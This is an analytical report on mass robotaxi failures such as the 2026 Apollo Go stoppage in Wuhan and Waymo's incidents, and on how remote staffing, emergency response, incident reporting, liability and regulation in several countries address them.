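On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. The first stopped at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (The Express Tribune, 2026). The company has over 1,000 in the city. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic (GDN Online). There were minor collisions but no injuries.

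Wuhan police suspected a system failure and were still investigating the cause. If they were right, the fault began inside the company. In San Francisco it began in the electricity grid, and Waymo's cars mostly kept working while they waited. More remote agents would probably not have helped much in Wuhan if the cars could not act on their advice.

Both companies, however, handled problems one car at a time, the approach Smith had criticised. Staff who work this way may be slow to realise that a hundred cars have stopped for the same reason. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when a reporter contacted Apollo Go, a customer service employee knew of no widespread fault and could look into the matter only with the number of a particular vehicle.

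Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, when several of its cars ran out of battery power in heavy traffic and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). A remote agent cannot help a car with a flat battery, so to prevent this the company would have had to keep the cars away from the crowds or send them to charge earlier.

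Floods are another common cause. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas (Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026)). It also paused its service in five southern cities that month. On 18 November, it suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. because of flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. At least two cars blocked traffic that day. Suspending service before the roads flood would prevent more of these incidents, but it would sometimes strand passengers over a storm that proved harmless.

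### When remote staff call the emergency services

Remote staff also pass work to the emergency services on ordinary days. In a recording that TechCrunch obtained, a Waymo worker told a 911 dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned all the traffic around but "our car is not able to turn around". The worker wanted officers to drive the car away, according to The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*.

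Sleeping passengers are a more frequent reason for calls. If a passenger does not respond to a voice from the car's speakers, the remote worker often has to call 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the worker cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, but only about 3 per cent of these calls end with a trip to hospital. The remote worker cannot shake the passenger awake, as a taxi driver usually could, so calling is the right decision if she is unsure.

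Smith thinks that cities are subsidising driverless cars by doing this work, and that companies therefore have less reason to solve the problems themselves. The work is easy to overlook when the calls come one at a time. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, cites Missy Cummings's estimate that each delay involving a Waymo car takes about 20 minutes to resolve. At that rate, one crew could clear three cars in an hour, and a city would need 21 crews to clear 63. On 20 December, San Francisco's dispatchers were already handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual.

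## Which lessons carry over to driverless cars, and what the rules require

Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut six months earlier, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

Nuclear and aviation regulators wrote many of their rules after accidents, and some of those rules would suit driverless cars, but the comparison has limits. Unlike an airliner, a car can usually stop within seconds, although it may then block a road or an ambulance. Nobody selects and trains private drivers the way airlines select and train pilots. Fleets also gain experience much faster than people. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, about five lifetimes of ordinary driving, and the company can send a correction to all of them.

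### The rules in late 2026

American states mostly decide who may drive and where, while the federal government regulates how vehicles are built. An automated driving system is both a driver and a part of the vehicle, so the states and the federal government each have a claim to regulate it. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve cars before sale, but it can order a recall if it later finds a defect. None of the federal standards yet covers how well an automated system must drive or who may help it remotely.

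Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. In September, the Department of Transportation published a strategy for 2026 to 2030. The strategy creates no binding obligations, but the department promises an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on performance standards, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Agencies use such a notice to ask for comments before proposing a rule, so a binding standard is probably years away.

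Congress has been slow too. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway bill with a part on driverless trucks, passed a House committee 62 to 2 in May (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). But Congress then extended the old highway law until 11 December (Wilson, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, 2026). A broader bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, was still in another committee. Its January draft would have overridden many state rules (FreightWaves, *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, 2026).

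Two other proposals deal with remote staff and emergencies. On 31 March, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on remote staff's locations, qualifications and connection delays, and on what companies must report. He also asked NHTSA to investigate. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require an emergency hotline and a federal rule on how driverless cars support emergency crews. Legal 500 considers Mullin's bill unlikely to advance in this Congress.

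California went further on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules, partly to carry out AB 1777, a 2024 state law. A company that wants a permit must now submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV will evaluate these safety cases, whereas NHTSA only invites companies to publish voluntary assessments and does not comment on them. The California rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Federal and state politicians have promised to overturn the rules. In September, the state added another law, SB 1246, most of which applies from July 2028.

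Other countries have taken different approaches:

| Place | Who looks after a driverless trip | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A "technical supervisor" | Must be able to approve a manoeuvre or switch the automation off remotely, but need not watch constantly | Law of 2021, with detailed rules from 2022 |
| Britain | A licensed operator | Must detect and respond to problems during the trip | Automated Vehicles Act 2024; the government planned to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027 |
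| China | A remote safety officer, if the city agrees | May look after no more than three robotaxis | Trial national guidelines of 2023 |

A United Nations working party agreed on a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote planned for June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need a safety case, an audit of its safety management, tests, and a way to monitor its cars in use. Many European and Asian countries apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own cars.

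### Responses that people have no time to make

A US nuclear plant that relies on its staff to do something by hand during a fire must show that they can do it in the time available. Boeing, by contrast, assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The nuclear requirement carries over to cars almost unchanged, because it compares the time people need with the time they have, whatever the machine.

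UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems on motorways, applies this lesson fairly well. After a takeover request, the car normally has to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or steer without the driver. Britain's law similarly requires the car to keep driving itself during the notice period after a request, and to cope safely if the person never responds.

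The rules for Level 2 cars are weaker. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires these cars to warn a driver who has looked away from the road for about five seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time. If a stationary lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead just as the driver looks down, she gets no warning before the crash. The warning can still improve her habits over a long trip. American federal standards have no equivalent requirement.

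California's rules also rely on test drivers responding quickly. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as someone who can take over at any time and perform the fallback "immediately". It requires test drivers to have a good driving record and training that includes recovering from hazardous situations. Its sections on test drivers do not require a second employee or a camera that checks the driver's attention, both of which Uber introduced after the crash in Tempe.

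Remote staff in California must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and keep it there. This is useful when firefighters need a car to stay still, but remote staff cannot act fast enough to stop a car in an emergency. When a Cruise car dragged a woman in 2023, its remote centre did not receive a video until minutes after the car had stopped.

Companies must tell the DMV the average and maximum delay between the car and its remote assistants, and how they tested that the service works despite the delay. The testing rules don't limit this delay. That is reasonable when assistants advise a stopped car, because the acceptable delay depends on what the car is blocking. A limit for remote driving would be easy to write. For example, if a car may travel no more than 2 metres before a command takes effect, the delay can be at most 0.45 seconds at 10 mph and 0.18 seconds at 25 mph, ignoring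 the operator's reaction time.

### Training for rare events

Airlines test their pilots repeatedly in simulators. Requiring the same of everyone who owns a partly automated car would be impractical, so manufacturers should avoid giving owners a job that needs such training.

Remote staff are much more like pilots in this respect, since a company can select, train and test them. California's testing rules treat two kinds of remote worker differently:

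| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years, with limits on violations, at-fault injury crashes and convictions for drink or drug driving | A valid licence |
| Training | For each type of task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific requirement |

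Stricter rules for remote drivers make sense because these drivers steer and brake. But an assistant's answer can also put someone in danger, as when the Waymo agent in Michigan said that a loading school bus had no active signals. Fatigue could contribute to such a mistake, and one American company has its remote specialists work 12-hour shifts. The lack of a fatigue requirement for assistants is therefore hard to justify.

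The testing rules also do not require an assistant's licence to come from an American state, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines could apparently qualify. SB 1246 will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. As Legal 500 describes the law, these requirements do not apply to assistants who only advise.

Germany requires a different kind of qualification. A technical supervisor generally needs an engineering degree or a technician's certificate in a relevant field, as well as a driving licence. This technical training should help her understand a fault in the car, but it is less clear that it helps her judge a street scene in a few seconds, as many requests require.

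Technical standards fill some of the gaps. SAE's standard on the levels of automation defines terms such as remote assistance and remote driving. UL 4600, an American standard, covers how to build a safety case for an automated product. BSI Flex 1887, from the British standards body, is a guide to human factors in the remote operation of vehicles, so it is the closest of the three to the problems of attention and workload that Bainbridge described. Companies don't have to follow its recommendations unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

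None of this ensures that staff practise rare events. Airport security has a cheap way to provide that practice. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags, and managers see which ones the screeners miss. A robotaxi company could put recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' queues, including a school bus photographed between flashes of its lights. If 70 agents each answered five such scenes in a shift, the company would have 350 results. If all were correct, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate for such scenes was below 1 per cent.

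A power cut needs a different exercise, because the queue can grow even if each agent answers correctly. The safety case that California requires must describe how the company tests its incident response plans, for instance with simulations or dry runs. A company could simulate a power cut on a busy evening while dispatchers call the hotline.

### Enough staff when many cars need help

Nuclear plants must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift. When a sector is too busy, air traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground or spread out their arrivals so that controllers never have to handle them all at once. Both practices could apply to robotaxis, but limiting demand is probably more useful because a company would need a very large staff to answer every car at the same time.

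China's guidelines take the first approach. If all three of an officer's cars need help at once and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last car waits one minute. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per agent, the last would wait 21 minutes. But three cars per person is expensive, because a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty at all times. The ratio also would not help much if the cars could not respond to advice, which may have been the case in Wuhan.

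California's testing rules leave the number to the company. It has to explain how it assigns requests and how it works out the number of agents it needs at a given time. This allows for improvements in the software, but the DMV needs a way to judge the answer. It could ask how many cars the staff can help before waiting becomes harmful. If each car sends one request, that number is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{A \times T}{s}$$

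where $A$ is the number of agents, $T$ is how long a stopped car can safely wait for its answer and $s$ is the time per request. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, and stopped cars begin to cause serious trouble after two minutes. The agents can help 280 cars in time. The 829 Waymo cars that drove through the blacked-out area would have needed 207 agents, or software that let at least two-thirds of them carry on without asking.

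SB 1246 addresses the problem more directly. From July 2028, a company must have enough communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperation sessions", in Legal 500's words. The effect depends on whether "maximum" means the number of sessions the company's staff can run or the number of cars that might need help at once. Under the first reading, a company with 70 agents needs capacity for 70 sessions. The second reading is much more demanding. Having enough communications capacity also does not guarantee that a company has enough staff to handle the sessions.

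When the DMV finds that a company's operations pose a risk, it can also restrict the number of cars in an area, the hours they run, or the weather in which they drive, without suspending the whole permit. It could use this power to keep a fleet small enough for its staff to handle, ideally before an incident rather than as a penalty afterwards.

### Slack and a safe place to stop

The gaps between aircraft give air traffic controllers time to correct a mistake. A driverless car can often get that time by stopping, but if it stops in a traffic lane, everyone behind it has less time to correct a mistake.

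Not all legal definitions account for this. California defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a car may reach "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". A car that stops outside a fire station on an empty street can meet that definition. Germany's definition refers to the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, given the traffic situation. That gives a regulator a better reason to object to such a stop, but it does not specify how far the car should drive to find a safer place. Under the first version of UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car would slow down and stop in its own lane if the driver did not respond.

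California's testing rules also require a redundant communications network and a description of what the car can do if the link fails or deteriorates. This is sensible, but two mobile networks may lose power in the same blackout, so a car that can reach the kerb without a connection is better protected than one with a third network.

Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a driverless-car company a geofencing message, which identifies an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The deadline does not apply to clearing the area, which may take much longer if cars are stuck.

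This should work well at a fire or a shooting, where the area is small and cars can go around it. It would have been less useful in the power cut, because an order to leave would have sent hundreds of cars through more dark intersections, and dispatchers would have had to decide which part of the city to close while taking calls. For an event that large, the company needs its own rule for gradually reducing the fleet before the roads fill up.

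If a car gets stuck, emergency crews need a way to move it. California requires remote staff who can immobilise a car and either let an official move it or make it move as directed. SB 1246 adds local incident technicians, who must be able to drive the car away or tow it. The company must send them immediately when a car is stuck or obstructs an emergency response. If Waymo had sent such technicians early on 20 December, firefighters might have had fewer cars to move.

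Federal policy may make this harder. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. In October, NHTSA also proposed dropping requirements for manual controls it considers unnecessary in such cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). A car that never has a human driver does not need pedals for ordinary trips, but a manufacturer that removes them should have to give emergency crews another way to move the car without a mobile connection.

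### Reporting incidents and near misses

Airlines learned to collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to reveal every danger in time. Robotaxi companies could do this better, because their cars record what happened and they do not have to rely on a pilot to remember it and be willing to report it. But other companies and the public learn about a problem only if the company that recorded it shares it.

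NHTSA's main requirement, an order first issued in 2021, covers crashes. California has added monthly reports on system failures and immobilised cars, as well as reports on hard braking. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists miles travelled, which are needed to calculate rates. It does not list requests for remote help, so the figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey may stay private.

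The DMV's definition of an immobilised car excludes most of the long stops during the San Francisco power cut. A stop counts only if the car is in an active lane, cannot go on, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away, on site or remotely. Fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops could have met this definition, because nearly all of them ended when the car drove on by itself. A car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour would not count if it then drove away by itself after an agent's advice.

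SB 1246 will probably close part of this gap. Companies will have to record obstructions, emergency events and how quickly their technicians arrive, and the DMV will publish summary figures for each company every quarter. Dispatchers could then see whether a company's response was improving, though only from 2028.

States could also lose some of their power to require reports. The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have replaced NHTSA's order with a national data repository and barred states from demanding crash reports that the repository already covered. A single repository would save companies from reporting the same crash several times, but regulators could lose information, depending on what it contained. If it covered only crashes, it would not replace California's reports on immobilised cars, though a ban limited to duplicate crash reports would still let the state require them.

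Britain has borrowed more from aviation. Its Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles in order to learn from them rather than assign blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold required information. This combination seems right, because it should be safe for an engineer or a remote agent to admit a mistake, but managers should not be able to hide one, as Cruise tried to do with its false crash report.

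Remote agents are a neglected source of safety information. They may know about near-mistakes that the car's data doesn't show, such as almost giving the wrong answer because headlight glare hid a stop sign. Agents are more likely to report these through a confidential system, like the one NASA runs for aviation, than to a supervisor who grades their error rate.

### Who answers for a mistake

Bryant Walker Smith told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that there are no driverless cars, because "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers", as quoted in CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. His view fits how robotaxis are controlled, since the company chooses the software, the streets, the number of agents and the questions they answer, while the passenger chooses only the destination.

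California now follows this approach for traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car break the law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which has 72 hours to respond. The company gets the notice whether the software or a remote agent made the mistake. This is fair to the agent, who may have had a poor picture and only a few seconds to look at it, and it gives the company a reason to find out what happened.

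Britain separates the roles more explicitly. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, and the company behind the system has to answer for it. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. She becomes responsible for the driving again when the notice period of a takeover request ends, even if she has not responded. In Germany, the technical supervisor has to respond when the car signals a problem, and the car's owner must take out insurance that covers the supervisor. The supervisor's duty depends largely on the car's signals, which limits the risk that she becomes a moral crumple zone.

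The truck provisions in the BUILD America 250 Act appear to take the same approach, because manufacturers of Level 4 and Level 5 trucks would take on the driver's duties. But the bill leaves liability law unchanged, so juries would still decide who pays after a crash, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Remote staff who perform the driving task would need a commercial licence and have to work in the United States.

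Test drivers are in a weaker position. California requires them to obey traffic law whether or not the automation is driving, so a driver can be at fault for what the software does. That is fair if she has a clear view and enough time to act, but not if the company gives her a second task or leaves her alone for hours in a car where she almost never has to intervene. In that case, the company should also be held responsible for a crash. Uber was not held criminally responsible for the one in Tempe. Owners of Level 2 cars have a similar problem, and the DMV's rules, which cover only Levels 3 to 5, do not help them.

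Under SB 1246, cities and counties can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. Someone whose heart has stopped needs help within a few minutes, so a 25-minute delay could be fatal without triggering the penalty. The 30-minute limit may be meant for cars that a company neglects. If so, a smaller penalty starting after five minutes would give companies a better reason to answer quickly.

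### What the crash rates show

Companies often answer their critics with crash statistics. At the same Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars were 10 times less likely than human drivers to be in a collision that caused a serious injury, based on more than 100 million miles of driving. He said they were 12 times less likely to be in a collision that injured a pedestrian.

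These were the company's own figures, but peer-reviewed research gives them some support. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in Traffic Injury Prevention that compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with police-reported crashes in the same areas. To make the comparison fairer, they left out motorways, gave more weight to the streets where Waymo drove most, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

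This method avoids the main fault in Tesla's figures, and small errors in the human benchmark could not explain so large a difference. The result is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on those streets.

One reason for caution is that the researchers worked for Waymo and used its data, although companies must also report crashes to NHTSA. Another is that serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A city choosing between robotaxis and ordinary taxis would want a comparison with sober professionals in new cars. Britain's Act requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average. Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. CBS News mentions an analysis suggesting that Tesla's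 robotaxis may have crashed more often than human drivers in 2025.

Death rates take even longer to assess. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. At its current pace, Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in a little over a year. California requires only 100,000 test miles before a company starts driverless commercial service with cars, a distance Waymo's whole fleet covers in little more than four hours. Testing over that distance can reveal common faults but provides almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

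Koopman has argued for years that a good average does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case. Passing a loading school bus is unacceptable even if the car otherwise drives better than people do, because it endangers children who get nothing in return. A regulator can accept Waymo's overall record and still require it to fix this behaviour.

Crash rates also leave out harm that occurs without a collision, such as the 40-minute delay of the ambulance in San Francisco and the dispatchers' hours on hold. To include such harm, researchers would have to link the cars' records with those of emergency services and hospitals.

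Rates per mile are least informative about failures that affect a whole fleet. Ordinary crashes are mostly independent, so every extra mile adds evidence about them. All the cars in a city go through the same earthquake or faulty update, so a day on which 3,000 cars drive normally is closer to one observation than to 3,000. If $n$ years pass without a fleet-wide disaster, the highest rate that fits this record at 95 per cent confidence is about

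$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ per year}$$

Suppose a fleet prevents 40 serious injuries a year compared with human drivers, and a fleet-wide failure would seriously injure 100 people. If such a failure happens once in ten years, it adds an average of 10 injuries a year, and the fleet still prevents a net 30. But after five years without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year, which would add 60 injuries a year, more than the fleet prevents. The true rate is probably much lower, but the crash record alone cannot show this. Driving ten times as many miles in those five years would not narrow the estimate, and using ten times as many cars to do it could mean that a failure hurts more people.
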